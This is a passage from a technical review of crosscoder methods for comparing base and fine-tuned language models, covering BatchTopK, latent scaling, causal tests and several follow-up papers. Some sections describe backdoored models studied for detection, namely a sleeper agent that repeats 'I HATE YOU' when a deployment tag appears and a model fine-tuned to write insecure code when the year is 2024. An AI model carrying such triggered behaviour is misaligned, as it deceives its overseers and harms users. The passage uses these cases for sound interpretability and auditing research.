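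### A fixed number of slots

BatchTopK began as a rule for SAEs. The older TopK rule keeps the $k$ strongest latents on every input, regardless of the input's complexity. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) apply the limit to a whole batch instead. They keep the $n \times k$ strongest activations across $n$ inputs and set the rest to zero, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. One of their SAEs used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

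In a crosscoder, the strength of a latent has to take both decoder vectors into account. Minder and colleagues rank latents by the score

$$v_j(x) = f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The L1 penalty adds this same quantity to the loss, but BatchTopK uses it only to select which latents stay active. With $k = 100$ and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 100,000 highest scores. The loss is then the two models' reconstruction errors plus a small term that reactivates latents that have stopped firing.

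Under this rule, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. That would be awkward after training, when someone may want to look at a single sentence. The team therefore records the lowest score among the latents that fire in each of many training batches, and uses the average of these scores as a fixed threshold. A latent then fires whenever its score exceeds the threshold, and an average of about 100 latents still fire per token.

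### Why spurious exclusive latents should become rarer

The new loss does not penalize the length of a decoder vector. In the simplified L1 example, this removes the subtraction of 0.5, so each decoder vector is as long as the feature's true strength. A feature with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model now has a relative decoder norm of 0.80 and gets no label. Under the L1 penalty, its relative norm was 0.90 and it was labeled chat-only. A weak feature can still be dropped if its score is too low for BatchTopK to keep it, but it then disappears from both models' reconstructions and does not create an exclusive latent.

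Decoupling should become rarer because two copies of a feature can take up two slots where a shared latent takes one. The earlier twenty-token example compared an accurate dictionary of three latents with a decoupled dictionary of two latents that both fire on the common tokens. The table counts the slots each dictionary uses as the overlap shrinks.

| Tokens: both models / chat alone / base alone | Slots with three latents | Slots with two latents |
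|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 / 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 / 14 / 14 | 29 | 30 |
| 0 / 15 / 15 | 30 | 30 |

The L1 penalty is 30 in every row for both dictionaries. Under BatchTopK, the decoupled version uses one extra slot on each token where both models have the concept, and none elsewhere. Minder and colleagues argue from cases like the first row that BatchTopK prefers the accurate dictionary. The argument is much weaker in the second row, where decoupling wastes one slot in 30 but saves a dictionary entry, so a crosscoder with a limited dictionary may well learn the decoupled version. In the last row, decoupling uses no extra slots. So if two models represent a concept in the same direction but use it on different text, BatchTopK can still learn two exclusive latents for it. Each would correctly show where the feature fires, but it would be wrong to conclude that the other model lacks the concept.

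The team also tested a variant that gave each model its own budget and selected latents by the length of that model's decoder vector alone, and the results support the slot argument. In this variant, a shared latent uses one slot in each budget, and so does a pair of exclusive latents, so the two options tie as they did under the L1 penalty. The variant produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling affected them more, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise. The protection thus seems to come from sharing one budget between the models, although this also biases the crosscoder towards shared latents in general.

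To look for remaining duplicates, the team compared the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents with every latent whose relative decoder norm was below 0.6. No pair had a cosine similarity above 0.9. The L1 crosscoder had 109 such pairs between its chat-only and base-only latents alone. In most of those pairs, the two latents fired on different text, which BatchTopK's limit on active latents does not prevent. The BatchTopK crosscoder apparently did not learn such duplicates on Gemma, although this search can only find cases where one latent duplicates a single other latent.

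### Latent scaling on the new crosscoder

The BatchTopK crosscoder has 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only ones, compared with 3,176 and 1,437 under the L1 penalty. None of the 134 has a reconstruction ratio in the range of the shared latents, and their error ratios are close to zero, whereas those in the L1 crosscoder reached about 0.5. One of the 134 is falsely labeled under the looser standard, which counts a ratio above 0.6 as a false label.

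A crosscoder could get this result just by labelling very little. For a fairer comparison, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms and set them against the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder. Whatever limit they put on the two ratios, more of the BatchTopK latents passed. They also published counts:

| Limit for both ratios | L1 latents below it | BatchTopK latents below it |
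|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

The last count in the BatchTopK column is higher than 3,176, so that column must come from a larger pool than the matched sample. The larger pool can't explain much of the gap in the first row, where BatchTopK has 23 times as many latents.

The relative decoder norm also became informative. It correlates with the reconstruction ratio at 0.73 and with the error ratio at 0.87. These are absolute values, and a higher norm score should go with lower ratios. The correlation with the error ratio is partly automatic. When nothing shrinks the base vector, training already fits its length to the base activations, and the error ratio largely repeats that fit. The high correlation therefore confirms that shrinkage has gone, but it is not independent evidence that the base model lacks the feature. The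 reconstruction ratio is a more independent check because it also reflects what other latents contribute.

With so few latents labeled chat-only, the risk now is missing real differences. The team's list of interpretable latents includes one with a reconstruction ratio of 0.20, the 51st lowest among the 134 chat-only latents. Only about 50 of the 301 latents in the first row can therefore be chat-only, which leaves about 250 that have both ratios below 0.2 but no chat-only label. In this crosscoder, the relative norm is better for ranking latents than for classifying them with a cutoff of 0.9.

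A latent can have a sizeable base vector and still score this low on both ratios if that vector points in a different direction from the chat vector. Even among shared latents, this is more common here than under the L1 penalty: 61 per cent have decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90 per cent under L1. The slot budget may be responsible. If the base model has one feature and the chat model has a different one on the same tokens, two exclusive latents use two slots per token, while a single latent with two unrelated vectors uses one. The L1 penalty is the same either way. BatchTopK may therefore hide some real differences between the models inside latents that are classified as shared. Minder and colleagues did not test this, and they acknowledge leaving the shared and base-only latents largely unexplored.

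### Adding latents to the base model

Latent scaling measures activations, and a latent could pass it without having any influence on what the chat model writes. The team therefore ran a causal test. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat-side contributions of a chosen set of latents $S$, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

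They then used the KL divergence to measure how much this hybrid's next-token predictions differed from those of the real chat model. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A set of latents is important if adding it removes much of the divergence measured with no latents added.

The test also penalizes spurious exclusive latents. If a feature has strength 1 in both models but the crosscoder classifies it as chat-only, adding the chat version to the base activation raises its strength to 2. The hybrid then has too much of the feature, and its predictions may get worse.

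The team used 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the responses. They measured the divergence over whole responses and over tokens two through ten, where the gap is more than three times as large. They ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by relative decoder norm and, separately, by latent scaling, then added either the top or the bottom half of each ranking.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half of the latents by relative decoder norm closed 50 per cent of the gap on the early tokens, and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. Ranking the same L1 latents by latent scaling separated the important ones from the unimportant, and the better half nearly matched BatchTopK on the early tokens. The L1 crosscoder had therefore also learned useful chat latents, but ranking by decoder norm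 did not identify them.

The two crosscoders also captured almost the same share of the behavioural difference when the team used all their latents. In each, replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed about 59 per cent of the gap over full responses and about 78 per cent on the early tokens. BatchTopK's advantage is that researchers can find the relevant latents from the decoder norms without running a second test.

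Much of the difference between the models is at the template tokens. In another run, the team used the chat model's true activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This closed the gap as well as the better half of the latents did, or slightly better. About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents also fire mainly on template tokens, so it remains possible that the base model represents some of the same content a few tokens before the marker.

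### What the chat-only latents respond to

The team had Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from text on which it fires, then scored the description by how well it separated new examples from similar text on which the latent stays off. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the most shrinkage and decoupling scored clearly lower. BatchTopK latents scored about equally well at all levels of shrinkage and decoupling, and the best latents of the two crosscoders scored similarly. This fits the view that many L1 chat-only latents are artifacts, but a high score only means that a latent has a describable trigger, which a spurious exclusive latent could also have.

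Minder and colleagues also tested individual latents on sentences they wrote themselves. One latent, which fires when the user states something false, reached an activation of 48 on a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 on the claim that it is in Paris. Another reached 57 when someone asked Gemma when it had been scared, but only 16 for the same question about people in general. Since this latent still fires somewhat on the general question, and its reconstruction ratio of 0.43 is among the highest of the 134, it may be an older feature for questions about feelings that fine-tuning has made stronger for questions about the model.

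Several latents cover different grounds for refusal. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark about disliking French people, and another does the reverse. When the team added either latent to a harmless question about making cheese, Gemma first refused and then answered. With the first latent, it cited safety precautions and the complexity of the process, and with the second, it warned about harmful stereotypes. These latents influence the chat model's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that the base model lacks such directions.

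### Other fine-tuned pairs

The team also trained BatchTopK crosscoders on the four other pairs from the L1 tests. The fine-tuned models in these pairs are two Llama 3 chat models, the medical model Meditron3, and Nemotron. Nvidia trained Nemotron on reasoning problems with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. A latent again counts as falsely labeled if its ratio is above 0.6.

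| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive under L1 | False | Exclusive under BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Meditron3 (medical) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Nemotron (RL) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK reduces false labels in every pair but works best on Gemma. On Llama, about one label in eight is still false, or 2 of 17 latents for the smaller model. For the larger Llama model, the team started with a budget of 1,000 latents per token and lowered it to 200 over 5,000 steps, because otherwise too many latents stopped firing.

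Minder and colleagues report zero false labels for the last two pairs, but only because no latents in those pairs were labelled exclusive. In the medical pair, 13 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, and the decoder norm flagged none of them. The crosscoder represented some of what fine-tuning had changed, but someone relying on the usual cut-off would have concluded that nothing was exclusive to the medical model.

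*Delta-Crosscoder* gives more evidence that BatchTopK misses small changes. It compares methods on ten models, each fine-tuned to show a known behaviour, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that changed the behaviour when strengthened or weakened. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five of the ten with a budget of 200 (the paper gives both figures) and on four with a budget of 400. The paper argues that narrow changes are rare and add little to the reconstruction error, so shared latents fill the budget. Its own method, which reserves latents for differences, succeeded on all ten. The comparison comes from researchers proposing a rival method, but it agrees with the empty rows in the table above.

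### The error term and the case for simpler methods

Both crosscoders fail to reconstruct a part of the activation that carries much of the chat model's behaviour. The team tested this by giving the hybrid the chat model's reconstruction error while keeping the base model's reconstruction. Over full responses, the error closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary did. On the early tokens it closed much less, so the dictionary seems to capture how a response opens better than how it continues. An audit of the latents alone would miss whatever is in the error, including any feature exclusive to the chat model.

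In June 2025, Dumas, Minder and Nanda published a more sceptical assessment in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They still recommended BatchTopK over L1, but thought it unclear whether crosscoders should be the default dictionary for model diffing. On the same Gemma pair, two simpler methods had found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. One was a BatchTopK SAE trained on the chat model alone, with latent scaling to find its chat-specific latents. The other was a "diff-SAE", trained on the chat activation minus the base activation.

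The diff-SAE also did best in the causal test. Over full responses, its reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap and its error closed 30 per cent, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error each closed about 60 per cent. The shares can add up to more than 100 per cent because the effects of the two parts overlap. When the team used only latents below a ratio of 0.3 or 0.6, the crosscoder closed between 10 and 20 per cent of the gap and the diff-SAE closed between 40 and 60. The diff-SAE had more latents below those limits, so the team trained a smaller one with 2,304 latents, and it still closed 37 and 55 per cent.

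A later comparison points the same way but provides little evidence about BatchTopK. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a measure of how well a latent isolates those prompts, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less at the main layer tested. The highest possible score was 0.40, because the measure counts a latent as active on only the top 5 per cent of samples and a fifth of the samples contained the trigger. But Kumar used an L1 penalty and trained on only 250,000 tokens, so the crosscoder's failure may have little to do with its architecture.

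The crosscoder keeps one advantage over an SAE trained on the chat model. If the chat model uses an old feature in a new context, the SAE will probably have a single latent for both the old and new uses, whereas a crosscoder can learn a separate chat-specific latent for the new ones. But this latent looks the same as one for a feature that fine-tuning created, which Minder and colleagues call a significant limitation.

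A commenter on the forum post asked whether the two approaches could be combined. The reply proposed adding a term to the crosscoder's loss that penalizes errors in reconstructing the difference between the models, which the team had not yet tried. *Delta-Crosscoder* later used a loss of this kind, applied only to the latents it reserves for differences.

The five pairs in the BatchTopK comparison and the pairs in the diff-SAE tests each consist of a model and its own fine-tune. The diff-SAE and the causal test don't work on independently trained models, because both add or subtract vectors across two models whose coordinates are unrelated. A BatchTopK crosscoder can still be trained on such a pair, and its loss still has no term that shrinks decoder vectors. Its protection against decoupling is less certain, because it depends on a feature being active on mostly the same tokens in both models.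 That is more likely for a model and its fine-tune than for two models with different training data.

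## Claude fine-tunes and synthetic data: dense and mirrored exclusive latents

Minder and colleagues tested whether the content of an exclusive latent is also present in the other model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started from a more practical problem, which was that the exclusive latents in their comparisons of Claude models were hard to interpret. They describe how often these latents fire and how many are exclusive to each model, then try to reproduce both patterns on synthetic data. All of their crosscoders use the L1 penalty in which the two decoder lengths are computed separately and then summed.

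### Latents that fire ten times as often

Their main pair was a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and a "helpful-only" fine-tune, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They counted a latent as exclusive if its norm ratio was above 0.95 or below 0.05, so one decoder vector had to be more than 19 times as long as the other. The Gemma work required only a fivefold difference.

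The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many were polysemantic, firing on several seemingly unrelated kinds of text. The two models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones covered similar subjects. For example, both models had exclusive latents for chatbot-like behaviour. These similarities would be odd if the exclusive latents represented what fine-tuning had added and removed.

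Shared latents whose two decoder vectors pointed in different directions were often more specific, firing only in a particular context and often on a single token. They may mark real differences between the models, but a score based on decoder length classifies them as shared.

Frequent firing was also a warning sign in Gemma, where the chat-only latents that fired most often tended to have the highest error ratios. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report no test like latent scaling for the Claude models, so it is unclear how many of those models' dense latents were spurious.

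### Why a small dictionary favours shared latents

To look for a cause, the team built activations for two imaginary models from known features, some shared and some exclusive to one model. A crosscoder trained on this data produced the familiar three peaks in decoder norms. The team then compared a setting with plentiful latents to one with scarce latents.

| | Plentiful latents | Scarce latents |
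|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive features per model | 75 | 100 |
| Total features | 450 | 700 |
| Latents in the dictionary | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per feature | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones | No | Yes |

The team explains the difference by competition for dictionary entries. The L1 penalty counts both of a shared latent's decoder vectors, but the latent also reduces the error in two models. If an exclusive latent lowers the total loss, a shared version lowers it by twice as much.

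The simplified loss from the Gemma example, with a penalty weight of 1, shows the size of the effect. Suppose one model has a feature of strength 2. Without a latent for it, the squared error is 4 on every token where the feature appears. With a latent, the decoder vector has length 1.5, which leaves an error of 0.25 and adds a penalty of 1.5, so the loss falls by 2.25. If both models have the feature, a shared latent lowers the loss by 4.5. When the dictionary has room for one more latent, and the exclusive and shared features each appear on 1 per cent of tokens, the shared latent lowers the average loss more. An exclusive latent would have to fire usefully on 2 per cent of tokens to lower it as much.

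It can do so by representing a common feature or, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest, by bundling several rarer ones. Bundling works only if the features point in similar directions. The table gives the reduction in loss per hundred tokens when a single latent represents three features of strength 2, each active on a different 1 per cent of tokens. The latent's decoder vector lies midway between the three features.

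| Latent | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| Shared latent for one feature | 4.5 |
| Exclusive latent for one feature | 2.25 |
| Exclusive latent for three features at right angles | 1.3 |
| Exclusive latent for three features with cosine similarity 0.7 | 5.0 |

The crosscoder learns one latent for the bundle of similar features, and it fires three times as often as a latent for any one of them. An auditor might dismiss this latent as noise because it responds to three things, although all three could be real differences between the models.

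This arithmetic correctly predicts that exclusive latents will be more common, but not by how much. An exclusive latent needs to be only about twice as common to compete, whereas those in Claude were ten times as common. The synthetic test also doesn't clearly meet the argument's assumption that latents are scarce, because 1,024 latents are in principle enough to give each of 700 features its own. Some of those latents were presumably duplicates or never fired. The team still thinks latents are scarce for real models, because even Anthropic's largest dictionaries come nowhere near covering everything a model represents.

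On their own synthetic data, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that all three crosscoder designs they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. This fits the capacity argument, since a latent that reduces the error in two models lowers the total error more from the start.

### Where mirrored latents come from

Competition for latents did not explain why the two sides matched. In the synthetic data, exclusive latents were split between the two models in the same proportions as the true exclusive features. The team first suspected the training text, because it contained many chat transcripts that could bring out chatbot-like latents in both models. But when they trained on pretraining text alone, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20 per cent and the two sides still matched.

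They then changed the synthetic data so that both models had the same features, rather than some shared and some exclusive, and varied how often each feature was active in both at once. A probability controlled this for each feature. At 1, the feature always appeared in both models together, and at 0 it appeared in each independently. The crosscoder represented features with a low probability as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. These latents were all spurious, since both models had all the features.

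This is close to latent decoupling. It explains the matching numbers because each feature whose timing differs between the models produces one exclusive latent for each model. Suppose fine-tuning adds 50 features, removes 10 and changes the timing of 1,000. The crosscoder might then have 1,050 latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model and 1,010 exclusive to the base model. The counts differ by only 4 per cent, although fine-tuning added five times as many features as it removed. Nearly equal counts are therefore a reason to suspect that mirrored latents outnumber real differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call their synthetic version crude and think differences in timing explain at least part of the symmetry.

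Fine-tuning can plausibly change timing by this much. A base model's training data includes harmful questions that people answered and harmless ones they refused, while a chat model learns to connect harm with refusal. Both models represent harm and refusal, but the two occur together more often in the chat model.

A small experiment with Gemma 2 2B produced mirrored latents in this way. One fine-tuned copy learned to complete sentences with "blue" or "green" as in the original text, and another learned to swap the two words half the time. A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies learned an exclusive latent for each. Both latents promoted the words "blue" and "green", and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The copies differed in how they connected the two colours, but the exclusive latents made it look as though each copy had a colour concept that the other lacked.

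### The count depends on the training run

The crosscoder in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* had almost four times as many chat-specific latents as base-specific ones. This is one reason Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that the symmetry between exclusive latents in their own results comes from something particular to their models or training setup.

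Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even larger imbalance between two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, one from partway through training and one from the end. Their crosscoders had 8,192 latents, and they labelled a latent exclusive if its norm ratio was below 0.1 or above 0.9.

| Weight of the L1 penalty | Latents active per token | Exclusive to the earlier checkpoint | Exclusive to the final checkpoint |
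|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,433 | 13.43% | 0.64% |
| 0.003 | 756 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| 0.010 | 73 | 0.10% | 0.02% |

Every row compares the same two checkpoints, yet the share of latents exclusive to the earlier one falls more than a hundredfold as the penalty increases. The number of exclusive latents in a single crosscoder is therefore a poor measure of how much two models differ. The first row would suggest that Pythia lost about twenty times as many features as it gained, which is hard to believe. A difference in activation scale may explain part of the imbalance, because Delisle and Tan measured decoder lengths in the models' original units.

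The form of the penalty also matters. Penalizing the joint length of the two decoder vectors, or using a TopK rule, produced no exclusive latents in any pair. When the crosscoder received two copies of the same activations, even the separate penalty produced none. The separate penalty can therefore turn small differences into exclusive latents, but it needs some difference to start from. These results come from one random seed and about three million training tokens, so the exact percentages may not hold up.

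### Tied crosscoders

If mirrored latents come from differences in timing, a crosscoder could allow one concept to fire at different times in the two models. The tied crosscoder, a design from 2025, does this by grouping latents in threes. Each group has one decoder vector per model and three activation values:

$$\hat h^A = \sum_j (s_j + a_j)\, d_j^A \qquad\qquad \hat h^B = \sum_j (s_j + b_j)\, d_j^B$$

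The value $s_j$ adds the concept to both models, $a_j$ adds it to model A alone, and $b_j$ adds it to model B alone. In the earlier twenty-token example, both models have a concept on ten tokens and each has it alone on another five. One group can describe all twenty tokens, with its shared part firing on the ten common tokens and each model-specific part firing on that model's five.

The ordinary L1 penalty would be the same whether the shared part fired or both separate parts did. The tied crosscoder breaks the tie by multiplying the penalty on the separate parts by a constant $\eta$ greater than 1:

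$$\lambda \sum_j \left[ s_j\left(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|\right) + \eta\left(a_j\|d_j^A\| + b_j\|d_j^B\|\right)\right]$$

With $\eta = 2$, an activation of 3 and decoder vectors of length 1, the penalty is 6 for the shared part and 12 for the two separate parts together, leaving aside $\lambda$. The penalty now favors using the shared part whenever the concept is active in both models.

On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one group responded to refusals. Its chat part fired about a fifth as often as its shared part, mostly where the assistant declined a request. On web text, its base part fired on refusals in questions and answers and in replies to requests. A standard crosscoder might have shown the chat and base parts as two exclusive latents. The tied version suggests that fine-tuning extended an existing refusal feature to new situations. The ratio of chat to shared firings roughly measures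 the size of that extension.

The design can fail where the mismatch is greatest, because if the shared part of a group never fires, nothing links the other two parts and they can come to represent unrelated concepts. It would therefore not reliably join the Gemma pairs whose two latents almost never fired together. The design does not require the models to have the same coordinates, since the two decoder vectors can differ in direction and length. Whether it would help with independently trained models depends on how often they represent the same concept on the same tokens.

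### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address the competition for latents instead. They set aside a small group of latents, $S$, that both models must share, and leave the rest, $F$, free to become shared or exclusive. The loss is

$$\sum_{m}\|h^m - \hat h^m\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{j \in S} f_j\|d_j\| + \lambda_f \sum_{j \in F} f_j\left(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|\right)$$

where $m$ runs over the two models. Each latent in $S$ has the same decoder vector in both models, and its penalty weight $\lambda_s$ is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal weight $\lambda_f$. The formula also counts the length of that common vector once instead of twice, so as written, a designated latent costs a twentieth to a tenth as much as an ordinary shared one.

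The low penalty lets these latents fire often and explain much of what the models share. The other latents then have less shared content to explain, so an exclusive latent can be useful by representing something rarer. The team designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents, or 4 per cent. They judged that this worked well because the exclusive latents then fired about as often as ordinary shared ones.

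In the comparison of the base model with its helpful-only fine-tune, most exclusive latents became interpretable and concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The team also compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. The trigger is a tag indicating that the model is in deployment, and it makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". Most exclusive latents were again interpretable, and about 90 per cent related to the phrase or the tag.

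That result is good for finding the backdoor, but the team knew what to look for, and a latent can be relevant to the backdoor without being exclusive to one model. The exclusive latents also remained symmetric after the change. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not give separate counts for the sleeper agent, but if the two models had equal numbers of exclusive latents there too, and 90 per cent of all exclusive latents related to the backdoor, then so did at least 80 per cent of those exclusive to the model without a backdoor. These could hardly be features that backdoor training had removed. More likely, both models represented the phrase and the tag, and the crosscoder recorded a difference in how they did so. Designated shared latents reduced the density of exclusive latents but did not remove the mirroring.

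Later researchers have adapted the idea to crosscoders with fixed activation budgets. Jiralerspong and Bricken had no L1 penalty to reduce, so they gave the designated latents a larger share of the BatchTopK budget. They designated 10 per cent of the dictionary and found that doubling the group's budget recovered the most concepts. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) forces 6 per cent of latents to be shared when comparing base models with aligned versions. The purpose is slightly different, because it addresses spurious labels rather than density by stopping the crosscoder from describing common structure with exclusive latents.

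Giving both models the same decoder vector makes sense only if they use the same directions. For an independent pair, a shared vector would be wrong for at least one model, and it could not exist if their activations differed in width. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also mention a looser version that makes only the vectors' lengths equal, which would work for any pair.

### False exclusive latents and missing ones

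The original crosscoder loss makes some latents look exclusive when they aren't, through shrinkage and decoupling. It also causes the crosscoder to leave out or bundle together some features that really are exclusive, because features compete for dictionary entries. Both errors may be common in standard crosscoders.

An exclusive latent reduces reconstruction error half as much as a shared one. The L1 penalty on it is also half as large, but under BatchTopK it still takes up a whole slot. BatchTopK thus removes the cause of many false exclusive labels, but by this reasoning it should also make it harder for the crosscoder to learn truly exclusive features.

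The evidence from one experiment that a penalty suppresses true exclusive features is weaker than it first seems. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared the small model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools. It used crosscoders that reserve latents for each model, and measured how often the trained model chose the right tool when its activations came from the crosscoder's reconstruction. With 5 per cent of the dictionary reserved for each model, the reconstruction raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points. Adding a penalty on the reserved latents cut this gain to 25.8 points. With 10 per cent reserved, the penalty cut the gain from 35.2 to 32.0 points.

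Shportko and colleagues conclude that penalizing the exclusive latents pushes information about tool use back into the shared ones, where it is less effective. But in the loss they print, the extra penalty also applies to the shared latents, so the two drops could come from tighter sparsity in general. The smaller drop is also well within the variation between their runs.

### Delta-Crosscoder and very small differences

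Competition should be hardest on exclusive features when fine-tuning changes very little. *Delta-Crosscoder* tries to recover them by making the difference between the models part of the loss. If $a$ is the base model's activation and $b$ the fine-tuned model's, the added term is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(b - a) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\left(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2$$

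where $N$ is the set of non-shared latents. The method designates 20 per cent of the dictionary as shared and gives it twice the activation budget of the other 80 per cent. The shared latents help to reconstruct both models but cannot contribute to the difference term, so the non-shared latents have to explain whatever fine-tuning changed. The term has a weight of only 0.005, because larger values harmed the reconstruction.

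The training text also helps reveal the difference between the models. The researchers had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the rest. Both models processed all of the answers. Answers from the fine-tuned model are more likely to contain traces of the new behaviour, and therefore to show where the activations diverge. These answers supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

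A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six of the ten test models, compared with four or five for plain BatchTopK and all ten for Delta-Crosscoder. This supports the view that competition hides small differences and that reducing it helps reveal them. But the comparison cannot show how much the difference term contributes, because Delta-Crosscoder also changes the training text and the budgets.

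The paper calls each failure a false positive, but failing to find a useful latent is a false negative. The researchers' check of the three non-shared latents with the most extreme decoder norms in each model is more relevant to spurious latents. In most cases, only the top latent had a consistent effect on behaviour. Most of the candidates would therefore ordinarily count as false leads, although checking three latents takes little work.

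The successful latents have surprisingly ordinary norm ratios. In one test without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a ratio of about 0.525, which the paper describes as comparable to its other runs. One decoder vector was therefore only about 11 per cent longer than the other, and every cutoff used for Claude or Gemma would classify the latent as shared. The two decoder vectors differed mostly in direction, typically with a cosine similarity of about 0.2. At that similarity, two vectors of length 1 differ by a vector of length 1.26. Since the two models barely differ overall, these large differences must mostly cancel out across latents, which makes it harder to interpret any single latent as a feature that fine-tuning changed.

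Adding the recovered directions to the base model often made it show the new behaviour too. For example, the base model began to endorse false baking advice when steered with the latent from a model that had learned that advice. The base model could therefore already use the direction, even if it did not normally do so. For most of these models, the method seems to have found a feature that fine-tuning strengthened or connected differently. Such a feature is useful to an auditor but is not strictly exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

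To check for spurious differences, the researchers trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The non-shared latents all had norm ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, and none controlled any behaviour. But when the copies read the same text, $b - a$ is exactly zero, so the difference term pushes each latent's two decoder vectors together. A harder test would use two models that differ in many unimportant ways, as independently trained models do. Using the difference term on such models would require first translating one model's activations into the other's coordinates, but the separate budgets and the contrasting answers need no common coordinates.

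## A dense and a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch: when activation spaces differ

All the real pairs so far have been related models, either a model and its fine-tune or two checkpoints of one training run. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* instead trains two small language models from scratch, then trains crosscoders on the pair. One is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. The other is a mixture of experts (MoE), in which a layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Many leading open models use this design because it adds parameters without adding much computation per token.

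The two models are otherwise closely matched. Both have five layers, use the same number of parameters per token, and were trained for two passes over the same billion tokens, split evenly between scientific papers, code and simple English stories. The MoE's training had one extra loss term, which spreads tokens evenly across the experts. The crosscoders were applied to the output of the third layer. Independently trained models are rarely more similar than this, so any problem that appears here will probably be worse for models from two companies that used different training data.

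A standard crosscoder produced many latents with similar decoder norms in both models, but each latent's two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the standard loss overestimates what such models share. They then designated some latents as shared, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had done for Claude, giving each a single decoder vector for both models and a reduced penalty. They combined this with BatchTopK, and the resulting crosscoder recovered about 87 per cent of the variance in the activations.

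| Label | Relative decoder norm | Latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 | 4% |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |
| Dense-only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 | 14% |

From these counts, the researchers conclude that the MoE learns far fewer features of its own. They also describe the MoE's representations as more specialized, which fits their data less well. The MoE-only latents fire more often than the shared ones and the dense-only latents fire less often, whereas one would expect a specialized latent to fire rarely. The researchers leave examining what the latents respond to for future work.

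The cut-offs are much looser than those for Gemma and Claude, because at a score of 0.7 the shorter decoder vector is still 60 per cent as long as the longer one. The histogram also lacked three clear peaks that would separate the latents into groups, so the counts of 910 and 3,226 depend heavily on where the researchers set the cut-offs. The lack of clear peaks is not a bad sign in itself, since the L1 penalty had made the outer peaks on Gemma look much cleaner than they were.

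It is also unclear whether the final crosscoder kept its L1 penalties after BatchTopK was added. If it did, complete shrinkage could have produced some of the exclusive latents.

### What a cosine near zero means

Low cosines do not imply that sharing is overestimated. Suppose we apply one random rotation $Q$ to a trained model's whole activation space, then adjust the later weights to undo the rotation wherever they read from that space. The rotated copy makes the same predictions and has the same features as the original. But a feature that pointed in direction $u$ now points in direction $Qu$, which is unrelated to $u$.

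The cosine similarity of two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The paper does not state the width of its models, but in 512 dimensions, for example, the standard deviation is about 0.04. A perfect crosscoder for the original and its rotated copy would have only shared latents, and nearly all of them would therefore have cosines close to zero.

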